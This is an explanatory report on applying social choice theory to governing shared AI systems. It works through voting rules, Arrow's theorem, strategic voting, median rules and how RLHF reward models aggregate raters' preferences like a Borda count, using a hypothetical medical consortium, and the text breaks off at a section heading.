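# Social Choice Methods for Governing Shared AI Systems

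## What is shared, and what has to be decided together

Social choice theory is the study of how a group turns its members' differing preferences, votes or judgments into one decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists among its central questions how a group can choose a winner from a set of options, what properties different voting systems have, and how a committee or expert panel can reach coherent judgments when its members disagree. Economists, political scientists and philosophers developed the theory largely with electorates, juries and legislatures in mind. In recent years researchers have also applied it to artificial intelligence.

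A shared AI system is a model, computing cluster, dataset or agent platform that several institutions or communities depend on and none of them governs alone. A member is an institution or community that takes part in governing the system and keeps some authority of its own. A stakeholder is anyone the system affects, whether or not they have a vote.

### Four shared systems

Empire AI is a consortium of research institutions in New York State that share computing. Empire AI's *Who We Are* lists ten members, including Columbia, Cornell and the Icahn School of Medicine, and explains that single universities could not readily build machines on this scale. SUNY, the state university system and a member, puts the public and private funding at more than $500 million. Even so, more than 300 projects queued for Beta, the $40 million machine that Empire AI launched in 2026. Columbia University's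 *Empire AI* reports that Beta and its predecessor supply 6.3 million service units a year (one unit covers an hour on one of the older graphics processors) and that each institution receives 700,000. This divides the supply equally among nine institutions, the number Columbia counts, although the consortium lists ten. According to Empire AI's *Governance*, the board includes representatives of the members, outside directors and two observers.

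Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released Apertus 1.5, a shared open language model, on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). A team from all three institutions updates it (hpc-ch, *Apertus*). A hosted service opens the model to all CSCS users and, by extension, to Swiss academia (Rietz-Pankoke, Russo and Anchisi, *Apertus 1.5*). Anyone may download and adapt the model, so a dissatisfied laboratory can leave with a copy, but laboratories that rely on the hosted service depend on what CSCS chooses to run.

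Cosmos is an example of shared data. It pools patient records, stripped of identifiers, from health systems that use software from the American company Epic. Epic's *Cosmos Governance* describes a council of 15, elected by the participating organisations, that oversees the rules of use. Nobody may sell the data or use it for advertising, and a violator can lose access permanently. Under Epic's *Cosmos License Agreement* (2025), outsiders who are not on a short list need permission from both the council and Epic. Contributors also grant a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence, which appears to mean that a hospital cannot take back records it has already contributed, even if it later dislikes the council's decisions.

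Estonia's Bürokratt is a network of conversational agents that directs a citizen's question to the right public body. The OECD's *Burokratt* (2025) reports that 22 public-sector service environments used it by March 2026. It fits the definition least well of the four, because a ministry and the state information system authority are responsible for the platform, and it is unclear how much control the agencies share. The agencies do prepare the data the assistant relies on, and Apolitical's *Bürokratt* describes coordination among them as the hard part. Agent platforms under real joint control may still be rare. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "federated governance" for organisations that deploy agents into a common environment under agreed rules. But when they consulted representatives of online marketplaces, insurers,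 financial services and start-ups, they found that as of mid-2026 organisations rarely connect their agents to one another deliberately.

People and organizations can depend on a system without controlling it. Empire AI's members have seats on its board, and Cosmos contributors elect a council that works alongside a vendor, but Estonian agencies rely on a platform that others run.

### A hospital, a clinic network and a university

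A hypothetical consortium combines these problems. A city hospital, a rural clinic network and a university share a medical language model and the computing cluster it runs on. The model summarises records, drafts letters and answers clinical questions. Each member has 100 voting staff, so 300 people can vote. Patients are stakeholders but have no vote.

The members want different things from the system. The hospital needs quick answers during the working day. The clinics have few specialists nearby and want the model to answer questions that a city doctor would take to a colleague. The university wants long training runs and the freedom to try new versions. Together, the members have to decide whether to use the system for a given purpose, which data to use, what the model may say, how to divide computing time, and when to update or suspend the model.

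### A map of the decisions

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) mapped the points in an AI system's development where collective input is possible, and matched most of them to known problems in social choice theory. They argue that meaningful control requires attention to every point. If a few engineers have already fixed the model's data and objectives, letting the consortium's staff vote on the wording of its answers gives them little control over the system.

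The table places the consortium's decisions on that map. The last two rows go beyond what Bachmann and colleagues classified.

| Decision for the consortium | Point on the map | Type of choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May the model be put to this purpose? | Authorisation for the use case | Yes or no; if conditional, a set of measures and a number for each |
| Which data go into training? | Data collection and curation | A division among types of data, after exclusions |
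| What is the right label for a disputed case? | Labelling and annotation | One of several, or a division of weight among labels |
| Which model design and training settings? | Architecture, objectives and metrics | One of several |
| What may the model say? | Fine-tuning and alignment; behaviour at runtime | A set of principles |
| Has the finished system met its targets? | Evaluation and deployment | Yes or no |
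| Who gets how much computing time? | Absent | A division |
| When to update or suspend? | Monitoring and maintenance, which the map leaves out | Yes or no, or a number that triggers suspension |

Authorisation can be a simple vote before work begins. Bachmann and colleagues focus on a conditional version, in which stakeholders state what a system must achieve before they would accept it. The group then chooses a small set of measures, such as the rate of wrong dosages, and a binding threshold for each. They suggest setting the thresholds with rules based on the median. Suppose the hospital would tolerate errors in 2% of answers, the university 3% and the clinics 5%. The median is 3%. If the hospital exaggerates and demands 0%, the median stays at 3%, but the average falls from 3.3% to 2.7%, closer to the hospital's real limit. Bachmann and colleagues call choosing the measures and thresholds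 together an open problem.

Each voter states a preferred mix of data, say of hospital notes, clinic notes and published research, and the voting rule combines these preferences into one set of shares. Theorists call this portioning. Voters can also mark types of data that they want excluded altogether. Choosing principles for the model's behaviour calls for multi-winner voting, which picks a fixed number of candidates from a longer list, in this case a list of sentences such as "refer the patient to a doctor when in doubt". The consortium must choose the principles in advance, because nobody can hold a vote each time the model answers a question.

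Choosing a model design looks like an ordinary election with one winner, but engineers can easily appeal to technical necessity and disregard everyone else. Bachmann and colleagues offer two ways to address this. Engineers can shortlist designs that are good enough for the task and let stakeholders choose among them, or stakeholders can veto designs they find unacceptable and let engineers choose among the rest.

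The map has gaps that matter to a consortium. It covers the making of one system, so it leaves out competition for hours on a shared cluster. It also omits monitoring and maintenance, which Bachmann and colleagues assign to larger-scale governance even though they note that a model's performance can decline as conditions change. A hospital that sees the model's advice going out of date needs to know who can switch it off. Their account of a deployed system also separates whoever controls it, typically a company, from the stakeholders, whereas the consortium's three members are both.

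### Profile, aggregation rule, axiom

Suppose the 300 staff vote on whether the model may draft replies to patients' messages. The vote is 80 yes and 20 no in the hospital, 45 yes and 55 no in the clinics, and 30 yes and 70 no in the university. The full list of votes is called a profile. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns any profile into one collective choice, ranking or division.

Simple majority among all staff is one such rule, and here it gives yes, by 155 to 145. Another rule takes the majority within each member and then the majority of the members. Applied to the same votes, it gives no, because the clinics and the university are both against.

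Even if three members each cast a single yes or no vote, they would have 6,561 possible rules to choose from. Eight profiles would be possible, and a rule could assign yes, no or a tie to each, which makes 3^8 rules. Most of them are absurd. Theorists sort them using axioms, which are precisely stated properties that a rule may satisfy or violate.

Anonymity, for example, requires that the result stay the same whenever voters exchange ballots. Suppose six hospital staff who voted yes swap ballots with six clinic staff who voted no. The total is still 155 to 145, so the simple majority rule still gives yes. But the clinics now favour the proposal 51 to 49, so two of the three members support it and the member-by-member rule switches from no to yes. That rule therefore violates anonymity. This is not necessarily a flaw, because the consortium may want a rule that gives weight to where a vote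 comes from.

Axioms can also single out a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that satisfies four axioms. The rule must give a result for every possible profile. It must satisfy anonymity. It must treat the two options alike, so that reversing every vote reverses the result. And when voters move towards an option, the result must never move away from it, and a tie must break in its favour. Any other rule for a yes-or-no question violates at least one of these axioms. For instance, requiring a two-thirds vote to switch the model off violates the equal treatment of the options, since it favours leaving the model on.

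Bachmann and colleagues apply axioms to the behaviour of the AI system, which they treat as a function that takes a question and the stakeholders' stated preferences and returns an answer. Anonymity, the requirement that all stakeholders be treated alike, is a weak test here because a model that ignores everyone passes it. They find participation more useful, which requires that stakeholders never get a worse outcome by stating their preferences than by staying silent. Since no one can prove that a large language model has this property, they propose testing the system on many inputs and counting how often it fails.

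### From Borda to language models

Social choice methods are much older than AI. Ramon Llull proposed deciding elections by pairwise majorities in the Middle Ages. In eighteenth-century France, Jean-Charles de Borda defended a count that gives each option points for its place in every voter's ranking. Nicolas de Condorcet preferred head-to-head majorities, but discovered that a majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of ranking three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking axioms. Computer scientists later took up the subject and have held a regular workshop on it since 2006, but few of them connected it with modern AI. After a meeting in Berkeley in December 2023, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued for making that connection in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse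 Human Feedback*. Developers train language models on people's judgments of the models' answers, and because people disagree, developers need a defensible way to decide whose judgments to collect and how to combine them.

By 2026 this field had its own surveys and workshops. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews results on training from feedback, including a proof that, under idealised conditions, a standard training method ranks answers just as Borda's count would. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) includes governance and decentralisation among its themes. Topics at a February workshop in Paris ranged from collective feedback to cooperation between AI systems (SC4AI'26e, *Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety 2026 Europe*). ARIA, a publicly funded British research agency, supported *Where Should Society Draw the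 Line?* (2026), a paper on collective consent, through a project on combining people's safety preferences for AI.

### How to combine preferences, and who may decide

Much of this work is about a developer who must combine feedback from many people. The consortium has to do that too, but it must also decide which questions its members should settle together and whose preferences count. Suppose all 300 staff accept simple majority as the fair way to count votes, and the result allows the model to draft replies to patients. The clinics can still object that the hospital should have no say in how their nurses write to their patients. This objection claims a domain of authority, a set of questions that a member may settle for itself. The hospital might answer that one dangerous reply from the shared model would damage trust in all three members. Patients could ask why they have no standing, or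 right to have their preferences counted, in a decision about letters written to them.

A better aggregation rule cannot settle these disputes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's standard definition, an aggregation rule applies to a fixed set of individuals and a fixed decision problem, so someone must settle who votes, and on what, before the rule can be used. Bachmann and colleagues leave open who exactly the stakeholders are. They propose that people decide democratically how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers. The consortium would first have to agree who sits on that council and whether its decisions bind the clinics.

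## Voting rules and why they give different answers

Suppose the consortium's members have settled who votes: all 300 staff, with one vote each. They must now choose how the shared model handles clinical questions. Under option A, the model answers every question. Under option B, it answers most questions but refers those about drug doses to a pharmacist. Under option C, it refers every clinical question to a doctor. The staff rank the options like this:

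| Number of staff | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | A | B | C |
| 105 | C | B | A |
| 75 | B | C | A |

### Four rules and three winners

Under plurality rule, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. A wins, with 120 votes to C's 105 and B's 75.

Instant runoff uses the full rankings. If no option has a majority of first places, the counters eliminate the option with the fewest and pass each of its ballots to the voter's next choice. Here B drops out, its 75 ballots go to C, and C beats A by 180 to 120.

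The Borda count gives an option points for its place on each ballot. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. B wins with 375 points, ahead of C with 285 and A with 240.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. B beats A by 180 to 120 and beats C by 195 to 105, so B is the Condorcet winner.

Each rule uses a different part of the same ballots. Plurality counts only first choices, so it elects A even though 180 of the 300 staff rank A last. A would lose a head-to-head vote against either rival, which makes it the Condorcet loser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, Borda noticed in the eighteenth century that plurality can elect such an option. Instant runoff uses lower choices, but only on the ballots of voters whose favourite has been eliminated. It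 eliminates B before using any of the 225 second-place rankings B received.

The Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago argues for electing the Condorcet winner, saying this reflects voters' preferences better than common voting methods do. Defenders of the Borda count disagree. Condorcet's method counts how many head-to-head contests an option wins, whereas Borda's adds up the votes it receives in all of them, so a large win can make up for a narrow loss. *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. The Condorcet winner beats each of the others, but beats its closest rival by only 11 to 10. That rival wins the Borda count by 44 to 38, partly because all 21 voters rank it above a weak candidate whom nobody puts first. If the weak candidate withdraws, the Condorcet winner also wins the Borda count, by 24 to 23. Scholars still disagree about which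 of the two should win.

*Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on machine learning, describes the choice of voting rule as a value judgment. The consortium would do well to choose its rule before anyone knows how the staff will vote, because a member who has seen the ballots above can make A, B or C win by proposing the right rule.

### From two options to three

With only two options, the four rules agree. May's theorem shows that majority rule is the only rule that satisfies four axioms: universal domain, anonymity, neutrality (reversing every vote reverses the result) and positive responsiveness (votes that move towards an option never turn the result against it, and they break a tie in its favour). Suppose 300 staff split 150 to 150. Reversing every vote gives another 150–150 split. Anonymity requires the same result both times, because only who cast which vote has changed,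 while neutrality requires opposite results, so the result must be a tie. If one person then switches to the first option, positive responsiveness breaks the tie in its favour, and further switches to that option keep it the winner.

With three options, majority rule extends naturally to a vote on each pair, but the results may not form a ranking. Suppose each member casts a single ranking of three purchases for the cluster: faster processors (X), a backup connection for the clinics (Y) and storage for research data (Z). The hospital ranks them X, Y, Z. The clinics rank them Y, Z, X. The university ranks them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y by two votes to one, Y beats Z by two to one, and Z beats X by two to one. This is the cycle that Condorcet discovered, and it leaves no Condorcet winner. Whichever purchase the consortium makes, two of its three members would have preferred the same alternative.

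A cycle also gives power to whoever sets the agenda, because the option that enters last always wins. If the members vote on X against Y and then put the winner up against Z, they end up buying Z. If they start with Y against Z, they end up with X, and if they start with Z against X, they end up with Y.

Cycles are more likely in some groups than in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that if all preference profiles are equally probable, cycles become more common as the numbers of voters and options grow, but even small systematic departures from this assumption can make them much rarer.

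### Arrow's theorem

Earlier theorists had examined particular voting rules and found their faults. Arrow started from the properties that a rule should have and asked which rules have them. The rules he considered take a ranking from each voter, with ties allowed, and return a ranking for the group. He imposed five conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule must work for every possible combination of rankings, however much the voters disagree.
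- Ordering: the group's ranking must compare every pair of options and must be transitive. If X is at least as high as Y, and Y is at least as high as Z, then X is at least as high as Z.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of X against Y depends only on how each voter ranks X against Y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the group always adopts.

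Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of voters greater than one, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except ordering. The Borda count fails independence because whether a candidate beats its closest rival can depend on where voters rank a third candidate, as the example of the 21 voters suggests. *Aggregation* states a weaker version of independence that the Borda count does satisfy. This version lets the result between X and Y depend on how many options each voter places between them, as well as on which one the voter prefers.

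The proof uses decisive groups, which are groups of voters that can determine the collective choice between two options whatever the others prefer. By weak Pareto, all the voters together are decisive on every pair. The proof then shows that any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group.

Suppose, for example, that the hospital and the clinics are decisive together, and that the members' rankings form the cycle above. The hospital and the clinics both rank Y above Z, so the consortium must too. The consortium must also compare X with Z. If it ranks X above Z, the hospital has prevailed alone, since the clinics and the university both prefer Z to X. If it does not, it ranks Z at least as high as X, and because it ranks Y above Z, transitivity requires it to rank Y above X. The clinics have then prevailed alone, since only they prefer Y to X.

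A member that prevails on one pair of options against everyone else can decide every pair. Suppose the hospital prevails in this way on X over Z. Suppose also that it ranks X first, Z second and Y third, while the other members all put Z first. The consortium ranks X above Z because the hospital prevails on that pair, and Z above Y because everyone does. By transitivity, it ranks X above Y. The other members may have ranked X and Y in either order, so by independence the hospital decides between X and Y whatever they think. The same argument extends to the remaining pairs, so the hospital is decisive on all of them. If we start with all the voters and repeatedly split the decisive group, we are left with a single voter, who is a dictator.

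How much this matters depends on whether the conditions are worth keeping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow regarded them as value judgments and recognised that satisfying them all is sometimes undesirable. The economist Amartya Sen proved that even weak Pareto, which looks harmless, can conflict with letting each member decide some matters alone. Ordering and universal domain are the easier conditions for the consortium to relax, because it rarely needs a full ranking of the options and, on many questions, its staff will not hold every conceivable combination of views.

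### Strategic voting

Arrow's theorem takes the voters' rankings as given. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) asked whether voters have reason to report them honestly. They considered rules that choose a winner rather than produce a ranking, and proved that no such rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
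- Resoluteness: it always produces exactly one winner.
- Range: at least three different options can win, given suitable ballots.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter who always gets their favourite among the options that can win.
- Strategy-proofness: no voter can ever get an outcome they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

For example, in the vote on clinical questions, C wins under instant runoff, and C is the last choice of the 120 staff who like A best. Suppose 23 of them falsely rank B first and A second. First-place votes are then 97 for A, 98 for B and 105 for C. A is eliminated, its ballots pass to B, and B beats C by 195 to 105. The 23 get their second choice instead of their last. With only 22 false ballots, B would still be eliminated first and C would still win.

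Some theorists see little harm in this. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argue that it is acceptable for voters to support a compromise they prefer to the likely winner. They object to insincere manipulation, in which a voter's false ranking does something other than support such a compromise. Others point out that a strategic voter needs to know a lot about how everyone else will vote. For some rules, finding a false ranking that works is also a very hard computing problem in the worst case. These obstacles may protect a national election better than a vote among 300 colleagues, who can often guess one another's opinions and easily find 22 allies.

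### Options along a line

Both impossibility theorems require a rule to handle every possible profile. Rules can do better if the options lie along a line and each voter has a favourite point, liking options less the further they are from it in either direction. Theorists call these preferences single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that such preferences rule out majority cycles and that, with an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner.

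The three options for clinical questions run from permissive to cautious, and the staff's rankings are single-peaked along that line. Option A is the favourite of 120 people, B of 75 and C of 105. When the staff are lined up by favourite from A to C, the 150th and 151st people both favour B, so B is the median. Neither plurality nor instant runoff chose it. Single-peaked preferences guarantee that a good compromise exists, but the consortium also needs a rule that selects it.

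No arrangement of X, Y and Z along a line makes all the rankings in the cycle single-peaked. A voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three options last, but in the cycle every option is some voter's last choice. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau 2025) derives the same conclusion from Black's result.

Numerical limits fit on a line naturally. Suppose the staff must set the share of record summaries containing a serious error at which the consortium suspends the model. Each person writes down a preferred limit:

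| Preferred limit | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of staff | 60 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 40 |

The median is 3%. No motion to change it can win, because at least 160 people would vote against any lower limit and at least 210 against any higher one. The median also resists strategic voting. Someone who wants 5% can write 100%, but their ballot was already above the median, so the median doesn't change. They could move it only by writing a number below 3%, which would pull the limit away from what they want. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that voting by the median, and certain related schemes, can satisfy the rest of Gibbard and Satterthwaite's conditions when preferences are single-peaked.

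A more cautious consortium could adopt the 75th lowest ballot instead of the middle one, which here would set the limit at 2%. Voters still gain nothing by exaggerating, for the same reason as before. The limit can rise only as far as about three-quarters of the staff would accept, so this rule requires a qualified majority, meaning a threshold for approval above one half. The drawback is that a majority will sometimes be unhappy with the result. Here, 160 people would vote to raise the limit to 3%. Because 300 is even, a consortium that uses the ordinary median must also say in advance which of the two middle ballots counts if they differ.

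Preferences can fail to be single-peaked even when the options are numbers on a scale. A doctor might like a 1% limit, because she could then rely on the summaries, and tolerate a 5% limit, because everyone would know to check them. She might like 3% least, fearing that her colleagues would trust the summaries too much. Preferences can also fail to fit on a line when a decision covers two things, such as error rates and waiting times. Discussion may help by getting people to see a question along the same dimension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes polls taken before and after group deliberation whose results are consistent with this, but adds that the idea needs more testing.

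### Ratings in place of rankings

A ranking records that someone prefers A to B, but not whether they think B is dangerous or nearly as good as A. Several methods collect this information. The simplest is approval voting, in which people mark every option they find acceptable and the option with the most marks wins.

Where people draw the line can then change the winner, even if the staff's rankings stay the same. If everyone approves only their first choice, A wins with 120 approvals. If everyone approves their first two choices, B wins with 300. If the 75 who favour B also approve C, while everyone else approves only their favourite, C wins with 180. Voters who only divide the options into acceptable and unacceptable can do no better than to report this honestly, but those with finer preferences again have reason to vote strategically.

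Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed asking voters for grades instead of rankings and giving each option its median grade. If five people grade an option A, B, B, E and E, its collective grade is B. This method satisfies a form of independence, since an option's grade depends only on the grades people give it. It also shares the median's resistance to exaggeration if voters care about how close each collective grade is to their own. Balinski and Laraki acknowledge that voters who care about which option wins can still have an incentive to exaggerate.

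The harder problem is that grades must mean the same thing to everyone. Nurses at a clinic with no specialist nearby may call an answer "acceptable" that a hospital consultant would call "poor", even if they agree on its strengths and weaknesses. A finer numerical scale would not help, because Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility persists even when voters report how strongly they prefer one option to another, as long as nobody can compare one person's numbers with another's. If such comparisons make sense, several familiar rules satisfy the corresponding versions of Arrow's conditions. One picks the option with the highest total welfare, and another picks the option under which the worst-off person fares best. The consortium could apply these rules to waiting times more easily than to trust in the model, because all three sites measure minutes the same way.

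### Acting only where members agree

A group can also settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, accept that people's preferences will not generally combine into a complete social ranking. They propose that an AI system should follow the partial ordering that society does agree on. In their terms, a system violates social alignment if it makes a choice that contradicts this ordering. The ordering gives the system no instruction on the pairs it leaves unranked.

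In the vote on clinical questions, unanimity does not rule out A, B or C, because the staff disagree about every pair. Suppose someone adds option D, in which the model answers every question and keeps no record of its answers, and all 300 staff rank D below B. Unanimity then rules out D while B is available, but it still does not help the consortium choose among A, B and C.

Korinek and Balwit suggest lowering the standard to near-universal agreement, so that a few dissenters cannot block a widely shared judgment. If the standard falls too far, however, cycles can return. A cycle among m options has m links, such as "X beats Y", and one person's ranking can agree with at most m − 1 of them, so the average support for the links cannot exceed (m − 1)/m. With three options, any standard above two-thirds rules out cycles, but with ten options it must be above 90%. Even without cycles, the result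 may not be a true ordering. If 90% of the staff prefer X to Y and 90% prefer Y to Z, as few as 80% may prefer X to Z, so the last comparison can fail a standard that the first two meet.

Agreement can also rest on a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Similarly, the hospital and the university might both vote to auction spare computing hours at night because each expects to outbid the other, though at least one of them must be wrong.

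The largest difficulty is choosing between options that the partial ordering doesn't rank. Korinek and Balwit note that people sometimes agree to let the operator choose. In other cases any choice will be contentious, and they regard resolving such conflicts as a basic task of governance. They also expect larger groups to agree on less. The consortium's model will handle clinical questions every day, whether or not the staff agree on how. If the members don't set a procedure for disputed questions, the people who run the cluster will end up deciding them.

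One response is to treat every disagreement as a tie, so that the group ranks X above Y only when everyone does. This gives each voter a veto. It also relaxes the ordering condition, since the group's strict preferences must still be transitive but its ties need not be. Gibbard proved in 1969 that, under this relaxed condition, every rule that compares all pairs and satisfies universal domain, weak Pareto and independence contains an oligarchy. This is a set of voters who can impose any strict preference they all share and can each block a strict ranking against their own. A consortium of equals could accept an oligarchy that includes everybody, but it should expect many ties.

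### Turning axioms into tests of a deployed system

So far the axioms have applied to voting procedures, but Bachmann and colleagues use them to test the finished AI system. They write the system as f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is an input, P₁ to Pₙ are the stakeholders' stated preferences, and Y is the output. For the consortium, X could be a clinical question, and the clinics' stated preference could be "Give advice that a nurse can act on without a specialist."

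A tester checks participation by running the system with and without each stakeholder's stated preference and counting how often stating it makes the answer worse for that stakeholder. With 200 questions and three members, there are 600 comparisons. If stating a preference makes the answer worse for the member in 30 of them, the overall failure rate is 5%. But if 24 of those 30 failures concern the clinics, the clinics' failure rate is 12%, so the consortium should ask for separate figures for each member. It should also repeat the runs, since a language model can give different answers to identical inputs and some failures will be due to chance.

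A system can pass the participation test even if stated preferences have no effect on its answers. The clinics would then get the same answers with or without stating their preference, apart from random variation, so stating it would never leave them worse off. Anonymity has the same weakness. A useful audit would also count how often stating a preference improves the answer for the member who stated it.

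An answer is Pareto efficient if the system could not have given another that every stakeholder likes at least as much and at least one likes more. Nobody can check every possible answer, so Bachmann and colleagues propose two substitute tests. The first is to sample alternative answers and count how often one is better by this standard. This works only if the sample includes good alternatives, which requires a close understanding of what the system could produce. Stakeholders can help by suggesting alternatives. The second test, which Bachmann and colleagues consider more practical, compares the system's answer with the one it gives when it receives no stakeholder preferences. If the stakeholders favour the answer produced without their input, the system has used that input harmfully. A system that ignores the input will still pass.

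Efficiency is also different from fairness. Bachmann and colleagues note that an answer can be Pareto-efficient even if it is ideal for one stakeholder and terrible for everyone else. A model that always followed the hospital's wishes could give a Pareto-efficient answer to every question. The researchers therefore suggest examining long runs of answers to see whether the system keeps disregarding the same stakeholders.

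These tests are still proposals. Bachmann and colleagues leave it to future work to apply their model to particular AI systems and to develop benchmarks, which matter because failure rates depend heavily on the test questions. They also leave open how formal audits could use such measures. A tester needs to know which of two answers the clinics prefer, but a short written preference often does not settle that. If a second model compares the answers for the clinics, its mistakes will look like failures of the system or hide real ones. The choice of stakeholders matters just as much, because an audit that asks only the three members could give a perfect score to answers that the hospital, the clinics and the university all like but patients cannot understand.

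## How training on pooled feedback acts as a vote

The consortium could ask staff to compare pairs of the model's answers to clinical questions and train the model on their choices, without ever holding a formal vote. This common method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that it closely resembles an election, because people give preferences over options and those preferences determine how the model behaves for everyone. The formula that combines the comparisons acts as a voting rule, whether or not the engineers think of it as one.

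### From comparisons to a trained model

In RLHF, the model first writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Nobody can compare all the answers a model might give, so the dataset is only a sample. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, groups RLHF with juries because in both, a few people judge a few issues on behalf of a whole population.

Engineers then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a single score, or reward. They usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which makes the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer z depend only on the gap between their rewards:

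P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the predicted chance that the rater prefers it is 73%. The engineers look for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

Finally, the engineers train the language model to produce answers with high rewards and penalize it for drifting too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

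If all raters share one standard and disagree only because of careless mistakes, the reward model estimates that standard. But if the clinics and the hospital want different answers, they have no common standard for the model to estimate, and fitting a single score to all their ratings settles the disagreement in some way.

### Why rewards follow Borda scores

Halpern and colleagues identify that way by setting aside two practical limits. Suppose the engineers know exactly what share of raters prefers each answer to each other answer. Suppose also that the reward model is unrestricted, so it can give any answer any score. Let D(z) be the probability that answer z comes up for comparison, and weight all averages by D. The Borda score of y is then the share of raters who prefer y to an answer drawn at random:

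Borda(y) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

A theorem shows that when all answers are equally likely to come up, the best-fitting rewards rank them exactly as the Borda count does.

The proof is short. The engineers minimise a loss, which is large when the rewards make the raters' choices look improbable:

L(r) = − average over y and z of [P(y ≻ z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z))]

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each answer's reward is zero:

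D(y) × average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)] = 0

Dividing by D(y) and rearranging gives:

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side is the share of comparisons that the fitted model predicts y will win. It is the same function of r(y) for every answer and rises with r(y), so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Ernst Zermelo published the last equation in 1929, in a paper on tournament results, and several people later rediscovered it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restates the theorem for RLHF and adds a small penalty on large rewards. Without the penalty, the best-fitting rewards can grow without bound, for instance when every rater prefers one answer to all the others.

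### How the majority's favourite can lose

Suppose someone asks the model what a patient should do about a missed dose. Answer A gives full instructions. Answer B gives instructions and tells the patient to check with a pharmacist. Answer C only refers the patient to a doctor. Of the 300 raters, 180 (60%) rank A over B over C, and 120 (40%) rank B over C over A.

A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, so it scores 0.6. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 100% of those with C, so it scores 0.7. (Counting an answer's comparisons with itself as ties would change the scores but not their order.) B gets the highest reward even though a majority ranks A first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the same pattern with five people choosing among three colours.

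Solving the equations for this example gives B a reward about 0.31 higher than A's. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although only 40% do. Training can then magnify B's advantage. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 10, training makes B about 21 times as likely as A.

Some defend this result because nobody ranks B last, whereas 120 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers. The classic complaint is that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

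Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students badly. The researchers prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot, in general, show which answer has the greatest average benefit. Similarly, clinic nurses with no specialist nearby could lose detailed answers they rely on because hospital staff find them mildly annoying.

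Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. In the missed-dose example, if 61 of the 180 raters who favour A falsely say they prefer C to B, B's score falls just below 0.6 and A wins.

### Duplicate answers

Now add a paraphrase of A that every rater ranks just below A. A wins every comparison with the paraphrase and still wins 60% against B and C, so its score rises to 0.73. B wins 40% against A, 40% against the paraphrase and 100% against C, so its score falls to 0.6. A now has the highest reward, although no rater has changed their mind about A, B or C.

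Language models often write many versions of the same answer, and the number in a dataset depends on how engineers sampled them. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard reward learning is not robust to approximate clones. Adding a near-duplicate can change the rewards substantially, however similar it is to an existing answer. In the paper's case study, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions that focused on romance earned the highest average reward on the original data, but those that focused on art ranked first after the researchers added near-duplicates. The paper does not claim to establish how often clones cause problems in practice.

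The missed-dose example is unusually sensitive to added paraphrases because all raters prefer A to its paraphrase. If they split evenly between the two, one paraphrase would leave B ahead by 0.60 to 0.57, two would produce a tie, and three would put A ahead. An engineer who samples dozens of answers could easily collect three paraphrases of A without meaning to.

### Majority labels

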